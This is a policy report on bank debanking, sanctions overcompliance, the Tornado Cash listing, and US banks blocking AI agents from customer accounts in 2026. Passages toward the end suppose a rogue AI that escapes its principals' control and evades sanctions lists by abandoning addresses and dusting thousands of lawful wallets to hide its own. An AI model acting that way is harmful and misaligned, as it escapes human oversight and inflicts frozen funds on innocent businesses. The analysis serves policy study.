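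In *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor criticized the strategy for explaining little about causes. Congress had asked the Treasury to interview regulators, nonprofits and others. Interviews can show how banks explain their decisions, but not how many customers the banks would have kept if checks had been cheaper or fines smaller.

Since 2025 the American debate has focused more on politics. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviewed the nine largest national banks. In *Preliminary Findings from the OCC's Review of Large Banks' Debanking Activities* (OCC, 2025), it reported that the banks had restricted lawful sectors such as coal, firearms, private prisons and tobacco, often out of concern for their reputation. Many banks also restricted digital asset businesses, but often cited financial crime as the reason. Adam Levitin,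 a law professor at Georgetown University, called the report a "nothing burger", according to Banking Dive. He argued that it showed extra scrutiny of some sectors but no refusals.

According to *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026), the OCC's final report in October 2026 described Capital One declining to serve both abortion-rights organizations and a gun-rights organization, and JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refusing commercial services to a conservative retailer. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents but could not comprehensively quantify how common debanking was or what it cost customers.

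American Banker reports that Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined thousands of alleged cases and attributed most of the documented ones to pressure from regulators and supervisors, not to political or religious bias. That conclusion is unsurprising from Cato, which has long argued for less regulation, but it is consistent with the surveys of correspondent banks, whose customers had nothing to do with American politics.

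### The banks' reply, and how to check it

Banks answer that many closures have sound reasons specific to the customer, which they are not allowed to disclose. This is often true. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* explains that confidentiality rules bind bankers, and that even the employee who answers the phone may not know why the bank closed an account. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away, but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext". Since banks stay silent whether or not they have a good reason, outsiders can't tell from that silence whether a closure was justified.

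British MPs wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to collect quarterly figures from banks on how many business accounts they closed and why, according to City AM's *City regulator should force lenders to be more transparent on SME 'debanking'*. This would help, but each bank would still choose how to label its reasons.

A regulator could learn more by comparing similar customers inside and outside a suspect group. Suppose a bank closes 1 percent of ordinary shops' accounts and 15 percent of pawnbrokers' accounts. If the pawnbrokers whose accounts it closed had far more alerts and unexplained payments, the bank may have judged them one by one. If it also closed 15 percent of accounts held by pawnbrokers with clean records, it was probably judging them by their trade. The regulator would also need to know what each account earned the bank and what it cost to check, because a bank might drop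 pawnbrokers with clean records for being small.

The regulator could also pull a random sample of closed files and check each for a reason specific to that customer, written down before the closure. These checks require banks to keep decent records, but not to tell customers what is in the files. Mike Greenman, a senior lawyer at US Bank, has urged institutions to "always separate financial crime risk from other risks", according to Thomson Reuters' *Debanking in the digital age*.

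### What reforms had done by late 2026

President Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025 told federal regulators to act against debanking over political affiliation, religious belief or "lawful business activities". The Small Business Administration then required its lenders to offer affected customers renewed access by December 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking*. This requirement is one of the few measures that could have directly given people their accounts back.

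In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed "reputation risk" from their supervision of banks. Under the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), examiners may no longer criticize a bank because of how a customer might look to the public. On the same day the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, proposed to "fundamentally reform" banks' anti-money-laundering duties, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*. That proposal could matter more than the reputation rule if the surveys are right that the cost of anti-money-laundering checks makes small customers unprofitable.

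In a letter to Stripe (FTC, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned the payment processor that cutting off customers contrary to its own terms of service might break consumer protection law. The letter cites press reports about a few customers and threatens a possible investigation, but it does not find that Stripe broke the law.

Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, said in October that he was not confident the banks' own changes would be enough and that the agency would consider further rules, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The CFPB has also begun to act against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

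Britain has put more weight on procedure, requiring banks to give longer notice before closing an account and to explain why. The notice gives an honest business time to find another bank. The explanation is less useful when the bank suspects a crime and has to keep that suspicion secret.

It is hard to say whether the reforms have reduced de-risking. The OCC could not measure the problem in the years before them, so there is no good American baseline. The new rules also leave banks considerable discretion. Banks can still be fined heavily for serving criminals, even though they may no longer face criticism from examiners over unpopular customers.

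### Would banks drop businesses that use AI agents?

Some of the conditions for de-risking already hold for these businesses. A bank knows the business, but it would also have to check who set up the agent, how much the agent may spend and whether the agent still follows instructions. No known test can show that last point. An hour of a compliance officer's time might cost more than the bank earns from a small shop in months, so small firms would again be the most likely to lose service.

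Banks have paid billions in fines over money laundering and sanctions violations, but none is known to have paid one for overlooking a rogue AI. That could change quickly after a frightening incident.

Refusing good customers would also cost a bank much more than dropping charities and money-transfer firms, which bring in a small part of a large bank's income. Any customer might use an agent, including the most profitable ones. As agents spread, a bank that closed every account used by an agent would lose much of its business. It is more likely to keep the customers and block their agents, as several US banks did in October 2026. That is a lighter measure because the customer can still pay bills by hand, though a firm that has built its operations around an agent may no longer have the staff to do so.

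Agents are also harder to recognize than money-transfer firms, which have licenses, or foreign banks, which have addresses. A bank that wanted to avoid agents would mostly find the declared ones. Other customers who noticed this would have a reason not to declare their agents, and the bank would then know less about its accounts than before.

The protections against debanking would probably not help much. Although running an agent is a lawful business activity, a bank that refused agents for fear of fraud would be citing a financial risk rather than a risk to its reputation.

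Businesses that lost access could turn to stablecoins, which many agents already use. Rice and von Peter warn that when banks withdraw, payments may move to less regulated channels. This would be especially bad with agents, because a rogue AI without a legal identity would probably keep its money in stablecoins too. Investigators would then have to look for the rogue AI among lawful agents whose principals no bank had checked.

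## Sanctions screening and overcompliance

A bank can drop a group of customers for business reasons, but sanctions require it to freeze the property of anyone on its government's list and stop dealing with them. The main American list comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, and includes people, companies, ships and crypto addresses. A government that wanted to stop a rogue AI from spending money would probably consider this kind of list, because a single entry reaches banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers at once, though a mistaken entry would reach them just as quickly.

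### How a listing spreads

US sanctions generally rest on strict liability, according to Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*, so a firm can break them without knowing it. Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, gives an example from the similar field of export controls. The Department of Commerce fined FedEx for delivering packages containing controlled goods. FedEx protested that it carries millions of packages a day and doesn't know what is in them, but a federal appeals court upheld strict liability. Verdier worries that a firm's only practical response may sometimes be to leave a market, so that thousands of legal packages go undelivered because of a few illegal ones.

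A listing also blocks the property of unlisted companies if listed persons own half or more of them, directly or through other firms. Suppose a listed man owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns half of a bakery. The bank has to freeze the bakery's account, even though his share of the bakery is only 30 percent.

Firms have reason to worry even below that line. In March 2022 the United States listed Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank itself was under much narrower restrictions, so most dealings with it were still legal. But a chief executive has authority over nearly everything a bank does, and Verdier notes that nobody could say exactly which dealings Gref's listing prohibited.

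One crypto wallet can hold many addresses, so suspicion about one address can extend to the others. OFAC has advised that unlisted addresses in the same wallet as a listed one "may pose sanctions risk", according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022).

### TransUnion's name matches

A firm that checks people against the list usually starts with their names, which many people share. In 2002 the credit agency TransUnion began selling businesses an add-on to its credit reports that looked for consumers on OFAC's list. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (Kavanaugh, 2021), the US Supreme Court's opinion in a later lawsuit, describes the matching rule. Software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth or any other information, and TransUnion marked a consumer as a "potential match" if both names matched those of someone on the list.

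In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The salesman told him that the dealership wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. When he asked TransUnion for his credit file, the first mailing left out the alert linking him to the list. He learned of it from a second letter and canceled a trip to Mexico.

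Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter between January 1 and July 26, 2011. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors in that time. These figures don't give an error rate, because they leave out how many people TransUnion screened. They also leave out anyone it flagged who never got a letter.

A little more data would have helped a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people share a name and one of them is on the list. A match on the name alone has a precision of 0.1 percent. If the other 999 were born over a span of 60 years, the chance that any of them shares the listed person's full date of birth is only about one in 22, so checking birth dates would clear nearly everyone.

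A jury awarded the class $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over TransUnion's careless procedures, because the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm. Justice Clarence Thomas thought those people had been injured too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. By the majority's reasoning, a business that a bank wrongly labeled as a front for a rogue AI might be unable to sue in federal court until someone acted on the label.

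The list has since grown quickly. OFAC added 880 names in 2017 and more than 3,000 in 2024, according to *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, a May 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of the Treasury. Businesses had told the Treasury that they spend significant resources reviewing low-risk matches and possible false positives. The Treasury removed 76 entries that month, including some for people listed more than ten years earlier with too few identifying details for continued screening. In July it removed another 84. Of these, 36 were for people who had died and 33 were for Iraq-related entities first listed in 1991 or 1992, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

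### When overcompliance makes sense for a firm

Verdier defines overcompliance as a firm applying sanctions beyond what the law requires by giving up a transaction it would otherwise have wanted. A bank might refuse to provide a sanctioned Russian bank with services that are still legal, or refuse to deal with a Russian company that isn't sanctioned. A European bank might obey American sanctions that don't bind it.

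Verdier argues that firms can't follow the theoretical ideal of doing every profitable deal that sanctions allow and stopping exactly at the legal limit, because the limit is unclear and finding it costs money. Instead, they compare what a deal would earn with the likely penalty, discounted by the chance of getting one.

Suppose a payment would earn a bank $40, and the bank thinks there is a one in 50,000 chance that the authorities will treat it as a violation and impose a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $100, so the bank refuses. A lawyer might settle the question for $1,000, which is worth paying for a deal that earns $50,000 but not for one that earns $40. Overcompliance therefore mostly affects small payments. The bank also rarely knows the odds for a particular payment, so it applies one rough estimate to a whole category, such as everyone from a certain country.

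A firm can get into trouble for trying to follow the rules precisely. Many foreign banks used to remove the names of sanctioned countries and parties from payment messages before sending them to American banks. They said their staff had already checked the payments and they only wanted to avoid needless suspensions. American authorities treated this as evasion, and many of the banks paid large fines. Settlements can also require more than the law does. In 2012, HSBC agreed to screen against OFAC's lists in every country and currency.

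Firms don't always admit to overcomplying. A European law forbids companies to follow certain American sanctions, so a company that fears American penalties may leave Iran or Cuba altogether and say it did so to protect its reputation or avoid the risk of money laundering. Firms' recorded reasons for refusing business are therefore unreliable, as are banks' recorded reasons for closing accounts.

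Verdier doubts that overcompliance is bad from the government's point of view, because clearer rules would take work to write and might help evaders. Smith and Poplin (2023), however, write in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”* that the US government did not foresee how cautious companies would become, and that this caution has undermined US foreign policy. In *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, Reinsch points out that Treasury officials who once traveled the world pressing banks to comply later traveled to tell them not to overcomply. Those later trips suggest that officials were not content with the banks' caution.

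### Tornado Cash

The closest precedent for a sanctions listing aimed at an AI is the Treasury's August 2022 listing of the software Tornado Cash. The software is a mixer, a tool that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of cryptocurrency. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court opinion on the listing, explains how the mixer works. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a pool, a smart contract for deposits of that size, and receives a password that allows them to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If the pool has only one user, anyone can see the connection, but with thousands of users it is very hard to match deposits to withdrawals.

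The developers uploaded the software in 2019 and gave up control of the pools in 2020. After that, nobody could change the pool contracts or shut them down.

Tornado Cash had lawful users. One used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. Another started using it after somebody linked his crypto activity to his physical address. More than three-quarters of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had no known ties to money laundering.

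On August 8, 2022, OFAC listed the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) calls it the first listing of a software protocol rather than an entity. According to the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals and others had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The specific thefts listed in the announcement total about $559 million, or 8 percent of that.

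Unknown senders then used Tornado Cash to send tiny sums to well-known people's wallets, a practice called dusting. The National Law Review explains that people may do this to alarm recipients who aren't sure whether receiving the money is legal. Several web apps automatically blocked wallets that had received the dust, according to press coverage cited in TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 1078*, a commentary for sanctions lawyers. Such apps usually don't hold their users' coins, so the recipients lost access to the apps but kept their money. A bank or an exchange that used the same screening rule could have frozen their funds.

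The web apps had some legal basis for blocking people who received the dust. In TURBOFAC's reading, OFAC's position was that the dust remained property in which Tornado Cash had an interest, even in a stranger's wallet. Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022) reproduces guidance that OFAC published on September 13, five weeks after the listing. The guidance confirmed that the rules "technically" applied to dust, so American recipients were supposed to report it as blocked property. OFAC added that it would not prioritize punishing late reports from recipients who had no other sanctions problem. The guidance did not exempt recipients from the rules, and it gave the apps no reason to stop blocking them.

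The guidance also let people whose money was still in a pool on the day of the listing apply for a license to withdraw it, and OFAC promised to treat these requests favorably. But applicants had to supply their wallet addresses and the time and amount of each transaction, the information they had used Tornado Cash to hide. Copying, publishing or teaching the code remained legal.

In November 2022 OFAC replaced its Tornado Cash listing with a new one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. It said it had not listed the founders, developers or users themselves, according to WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’*. Six users sued, funded by the crypto exchange Coinbase, and lost in the district court.

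They won on appeal on November 26, 2024. The law OFAC relied on lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The appeals court held that property has to be something a person can own. Nobody can own the pool contracts, because nobody can control them or keep others from using them. The court also observed that the listing had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, since the pools kept running. Meanwhile, some people could become liable because a stranger had sent them something.

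The ruling binds only the courts of one region, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) notes, and applies only to contracts that nobody can change. Levin, McDonald and colleagues add in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash counts as an entity that OFAC could list.

The sanctions stayed in place after the ruling, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). By then, Americans had been unable to use the pools legally for more than two and a half years. The DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that Roman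 Semenov, one of the developers, remained on the list.

### Payments for food and medicine

Sanctions programs usually allow payments for food, medicine and aid, but banks often refuse these too. In a 2022 report that Verdier discusses, the UN special rapporteur Alena Douhan concluded that overcompliance worsens the harm sanctions do to human rights. Aid groups and other critics blame overcompliance for shortages of essential goods in Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Douhan starts from the view that most unilateral sanctions are illegal, so her report is not a neutral estimate of that added harm. But Verdier, who thinks most complaints about overcompliance are exaggerated, takes this one seriously. He also cites the European Banking Authority on banks that refuse exempt payments.

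In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which created a humanitarian exemption across its sanctions programs. The United States quickly issued matching licenses for its own programs. It also told banks they could rely on the information they ordinarily have about a payment, unless they knew or had reason to know the exemption didn't cover that payment.

Verdier expected this to change banks' behavior only a little. An exemption permits a bank to make a payment but doesn't oblige it to. If a charity's transfer earns the bank $25 but takes $60 of staff time to check, the bank loses money even when the payment is plainly legal. He suggests that governments may have to subsidize the checks. He based his forecast on banks' incentives, a few months after the resolution. A proper test would compare how many exempt payments banks rejected before and after December 2022.

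### Why narrow lists fall short

The best argument for screening broadly is that sanctioned groups quickly work around a short list. OFAC listed the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers, in 2019. The share of North Korea's illicit crypto that passed through mixers rose from 21 percent that year to 42 percent in 2020 and more than 65 percent in 2021. OFAC listed one mixer, Blender, on May 6, 2022. Criminals then used another, Tornado Cash, to launder more than $96 million from a June 24 theft and at least $7.8 million from an August 2 theft.

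The listings may not have caused the hackers to switch, since they might have turned to mixers anyway, but a list of known names and services still left them plenty of alternatives. A list of addresses is even easier to get around, because a new crypto address costs almost nothing.

Verdier notes that precise rules, unlike vague ones, can serve as a "roadmap" for states that use their intelligence services to organize sanctions evasion. If OFAC announced that it would ignore any incoming payment below $100, launderers could split their money into payments of $99. A rogue AI could read the published rules as well as any state, and might adjust to them faster.

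The Tornado Cash listing may also have done more good than the court's remark about the hackers suggests. A mixer hides its users among one another, so when law-abiding people leave, the money of those who stay becomes easier to trace. Driving away lawful users may therefore have been part of how the sanctions worked. The same reasoning would favor keeping lawful agents off a payment network to make a rogue AI easier to spot, but doing so would harm the agents' principals.

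### A list of addresses held by suspected AIs

A list of crypto addresses would avoid mistakes like TransUnion's, because no two wallets share an address by chance. But if investigators wrongly attributed an address to a rogue AI, every firm that used the list would repeat the error. And if officials listed a type of agent, for instance by the AI model it runs on, thousands of lawful agents would match, much as thousands of Americans matched a name on OFAC's list.

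The entries would also go out of date. A rogue AI could abandon an address within minutes, while the entry might stay for years, as those for defunct Iraqi entities did. A business that had recovered its wallet from a hijacker would have to ask OFAC to remove the entry. OFAC opened an online portal for such requests on June 29, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The portal makes it easier to apply, but the business would still have to show that no rogue AI was involved.

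Dusting, or sending tiny unrequested payments, would be a more serious problem because the AI could do it on purpose. Suppose each transfer costs five cents, including the dust. A rogue AI could then send dust from a listed address to 100,000 lawful wallets for $5,000. If firms froze all of them and could review 200 a day in total, the last owner would wait 500 days. The AI's own new wallets would be hard to find among the rest. A rule that ignored such payments would prevent most of this damage, though launderers might exploit it a little.

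It is also unclear whether current American law would allow such a list. Coins are property, unlike the Tornado Cash pools, but OFAC would still have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest in them, and an AI acting for nobody is neither a country nor a national. The coins might belong to a theft victim or to a person whose identity the AI had used, and if the owner was American, OFAC would lack its usual basis for blocking them. Congress could change the law, as the appeals court suggested it might do for mixers.

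Overcompliance would probably be worse than under ordinary sanctions, because a bank can look up who owns a company but not whether an AI agent still obeys its principal. If banks were strictly liable for serving a rogue AI, refusing agents altogether would often be their cheapest option.

Verdier partly defends overcompliance with sanctions on a country. Those sanctions are supposed to hurt the country's economy so that its leaders change course, and a bank that refuses too many customers adds to that pressure. He contrasts this with money laundering controls, where blocking an innocent payment achieves nothing. His defense wouldn't apply to a freeze aimed at a rogue AI, which belongs with those controls because the AI has no reason to give up when an innocent business can't pay its suppliers.

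Officials could exempt agents whose principals are known, but, as with humanitarian payments, banks would be free to refuse them anyway.

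## Banks, payment firms and businesses that run AI agents

In October 2026 several of the largest American banks refused to let outside AI agents operate their customers' accounts. They blocked the agents' access without freezing money, so customers could still log in and pay people themselves. But the episode is the closest thing to direct evidence of what banks do when they find an AI in an account and can't tell who it works for.

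### The October 2026 restrictions

Meta launched an AI personal assistant called Muse in September 2026. Muse and its competitors can search for, book and buy things for their users, and some people gave such assistants their bank account passwords.

JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts, citing the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. On October 14 Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. Citigroup said it did not let third-party agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions. The broker Charles Schwab took the same position that week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents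 Move Money* (2026).

Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo also restricted agents in October. Royal Bank of Canada had done the same by October 28, as PYMNTS reported in *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). PNC restricted unauthorized AI transfers and payments.

Most of these banks allow read-only access or plan to. An agent with this access can see balances and transactions but can't move money, much like the budgeting apps that banks have long tolerated. That is enough to track household spending but not to pay a company's invoices.

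### What the banks had detected

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based largely on unnamed sources, reported on October 22 that major banks were finding unauthorized agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password. In others, agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills later said that "a lot of cases" were just customers sharing passwords with agents the bank hadn't vetted.

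"Unauthorized" can therefore mean that the customer allowed the agent in but the bank did not. According to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the banking industry said that banks typically flag and block these transactions but can't call them unauthorized if the customer shared the password.

One bank executive told Axios that it was hard to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a user had authorized an agent or the agent had "gone rogue" and got into the account. Bankers seem to use "rogue" broadly. The term would probably include a thief's agent with a stolen password, even though that agent acts for a person.

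An agent's activity is weak evidence of rogue control if it only appears independent of the user's instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep her spare cash wherever it earns the most interest, and three weeks later it moves $8,000 to a savings account at another bank. She never asked for that specific transfer and may be surprised by it, but the agent was following her instruction.

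Morgan Stanley blocked third-party agents even though its spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The bank could have failed to recognize such agents, but the statement suggests that the block was a precaution rather than a response to an incident.

The few public counts of blocked agents are small. PYMNTS reports that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many", since few people used agents that way in their financial lives.

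In the financial technology newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) notes that nobody had verified the most alarming claims in the Axios article. He adds that the blocks began about a week before the article appeared, so it can't have caused them.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Blocking happens partly because nobody knows who would have to pay if an agent sent money to the wrong place. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what American consumers can lose through unauthorized electronic payments, often to $50. But a consumer who gives someone else a card or password may be liable for any payments that person makes with it, including ones the consumer never intended. The same could apply to AI agents, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank lobby group.

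Suppose an agent sends $9,000 to the wrong account and it can't be recovered. If the law treats the payment as unauthorized, the customer might lose $50 and the bank $8,950. If giving the agent a password counts as authorizing the payment, the customer loses all $9,000. The bank earns nothing extra when an agent makes the payment instead of the customer, so even a small chance of having to refund $8,950 is a reason to block the agent.

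In June 2026 Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, told Congress that people were only beginning to consider such questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Banks have since begun to answer them in their terms of service.

Under terms that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through an AI tool as the customer's own and may block such tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). According to the new section as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", and the bank says it does not monitor or screen what agents do, even when an attacker has manipulated one. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves and keep proof that they did.

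Under the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May, a payment by someone the customer had appointed already counted as authorized, even if the customer "did not want or intend" it. The November terms extend much the same rule to software. They also define an AI agent so broadly that, in Faisal's reading, a scheduled bookkeeping script could qualify.

The terms apply only as far as the law allows, which may protect some consumers. Businesses have less protection, because the federal limits on losses generally cover only personal accounts. A company whose agent pays a fake invoice may have to bear the entire loss.

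These terms determine who pays but don't help anyone find a rogue AI. If an AI used a customer's password against her wishes, the bank could treat its payments as if she had made them. Wells Fargo would then risk less by giving agents access, but it would also have less reason to check whether they still obey their principals.

Other banks have taken similar steps. Citi revised its terms to treat AI transactions as approved by the customer, and Bank of America warned customers not to give AI systems their passwords, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, compared AI developers to children with a new toy and wants them to bear some of the losses.

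On December 7 PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to make customers liable for agents' mistakes. Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, so they may object to the new terms but not to the blocks. Making banks responsible for these mistakes would protect customers better, but it would also give banks a stronger reason to refuse agents altogether.

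The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules that would bind banks, merchants and agent developers. Card networks already promise not to charge cardholders for unauthorized transactions, which goes beyond what the law requires. Merchant fees cover the cost. The association also warns that agents looking for cheaper payments may switch to stablecoins or other new systems with fewer protections.

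### The deposits that agents could move

Banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent interest, so a household with $20,000 in one earns $20 a year. At 4 percent it would earn $800. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could move it overnight, and again whenever another bank offered more.

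To the bank this could look like theft, because an agent suddenly sends most of the balance to an account the customer has never used. The bank loses the deposit whether or not the transfer is legitimate, so it has an incentive to treat the transfer as suspicious even when the agent is doing its job well.

It is hard to say how much this motive mattered. Bank of America's stated concerns are reasonable. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace what an agent has moved. But JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, for moving idle cash, and Schwab is rolling out an assistant, Charley. A bank that allows its own agents and blocks everyone else's gains a competitive advantage whatever its motive.

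Outsiders can learn more once banks open official routes for agents. If a bank lets an outside agent pay an electricity bill but not transfer the same amount to a savings account at another bank, fear of losing deposits is probably part of the reason.

### What developers and customers want

The public argument has been one-sided. Mills, Albu and The Korea Daily report banks' views at length, but none quotes an agent developer. The developers' position shows mainly in their negotiations with banks. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design official access for Meta's agents. He had predicted that banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access, and he thinks they are now negotiating the sale of access.

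PYMNTS found that 37 percent of "AI power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing money and banking. These users are not typical, but they probably include many of the people whom the blocks affected. PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase, which is close to what Bank of America wants. Several executives told Axios that they would have to find a compromise because customers will want to use agents.

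Businesses outside banking are also restricting purchases by AI agents. Amazon blocked purchases through Muse, and United Airlines said it would limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily. Even if a company's bank lets its agent pay, suppliers could therefore refuse the agent's orders.

Congress or the courts may decide some of this. A draft US bill would require online platforms with at least 50 million users to open their interfaces to outside agents, according to OvationCXM, a software vendor. It is unclear whether a bank's website would count. Lawyers expect AI agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

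### Why an honest agent can look like a criminal

A bank that lets agents in still has to watch for crime, and the ordinary habits of an agent resemble some familiar warning signs.

| What a lawful agent does | Why | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money on within seconds | It has nothing to wait for | An account that criminals use to pass on stolen money |
| Works through the night | Software doesn't sleep | A thief in another time zone with a stolen password |
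| Makes many small payments | It buys data or computing power as needed | Someone testing stolen cards or splitting up a large sum |
| Pays companies it has never paid before | It looks for the best price each time | Someone emptying the account |

These signs are useful when people run nearly all accounts, but much less useful when agents run many lawful accounts, because those agents show all the signs at once.

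Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four signs appears in nearly every rogue account and in one lawful account in ten. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of about ten. If the bank assumes the signs occur independently, it will expect one lawful account in 10,000 to show all four, for a combined ratio of about 10,000. But if agents run one lawful account in 100, and all of those accounts show all four signs, the true ratio is at most 100.

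This mistake can decide whether the bank freezes the account. With one rogue account per 100,000, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 10,000 implies a 9 percent chance of rogue control, while a ratio of 100 implies a 0.1 percent chance. If the threshold is 2 percent, the bank would freeze an account that it should leave alone, because it counted one fact, that software runs the account, four times.

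The bank could avoid much of this by comparing agents with other agents. It can learn almost nothing from a payment at three in the morning if the account's agent works every night. It would learn more if the agent had paid only during office hours for a year. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments magazine, notes that the banks that coped best with scams had built a broad picture of each customer's behavior over time. Banks now also need to know whether the customer or the customer's agent is acting.

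Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, says many banks are poorly equipped for AI agents because they check identity only at login, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Any agent with the right password passes that check, including one that a criminal has hijacked. Athinathan wants banks to supplement their rigid yes-or-no rules with monitoring that weighs probabilities. For example, an agent that works at night would break a yes-or-no rule against night-time activity every time it ran.

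### How long a payment firm can keep a trader's money

There is little documented harm to businesses that run on agents. Mills, Albu and Dunya News describe blocked logins and payments, but none names a business that lost its account or had its money held because an agent ran it. The closest case may be the agent-wallet platform Bankr, which halted transfers in May 2026, but it was responding to a theft.

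Such cases might be hard to spot even if they were common, because a payment firm often doesn't have to explain why it closed an account. Two decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service about Stripe show how this works for human traders. Stripe collects card payments for businesses and pays the money out later. When it closes an account, it may keep the remaining balance for a while in case customers dispute their payments. People usually call this a hold, but it covers the whole balance, so for the trader it works like a freeze with an end date.

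In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5462885*, a sole trader called Mr K opened a Stripe account in April 2024. Stripe closed it in June and held £1,062.59 for 120 days. Mr K said the decision was rushed and automated and had caused his business to stop trading. The ombudsman found that Stripe had acted fairly and that 120 days was in line with common industry practice.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5641123* had a partly opposite outcome. Ms L had used Stripe since 2019 for a business in North Africa, a location that Stripe's terms did not allow. In October 2023, Stripe told her it had found payments that cardholders didn't appear to have authorized. It made a last payout on November 6, closed the account the next day and released the rest of her money on April 16 and 19, 2024, 162 and 165 days after the last payout.

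The ombudsman accepted a 120-day hold because disputes might arise in that time, but he did not accept the extra six weeks. He also found that Stripe should have given at least a month's notice of the closure, since he saw no evidence that the risk was immediate. Stripe had to pay 8 percent annual interest on the money for the extra days, plus £100. For a balance of £10,000 held 45 extra days, the interest would be about £99.

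Neither trader learned exactly what Stripe suspected, because Stripe gave its reasons to the ombudsman in confidence. The ombudsman's final decisions also came too late to shorten the holds. Mr K and Ms L were still waiting for them in spring 2025, months after Stripe had released their money.

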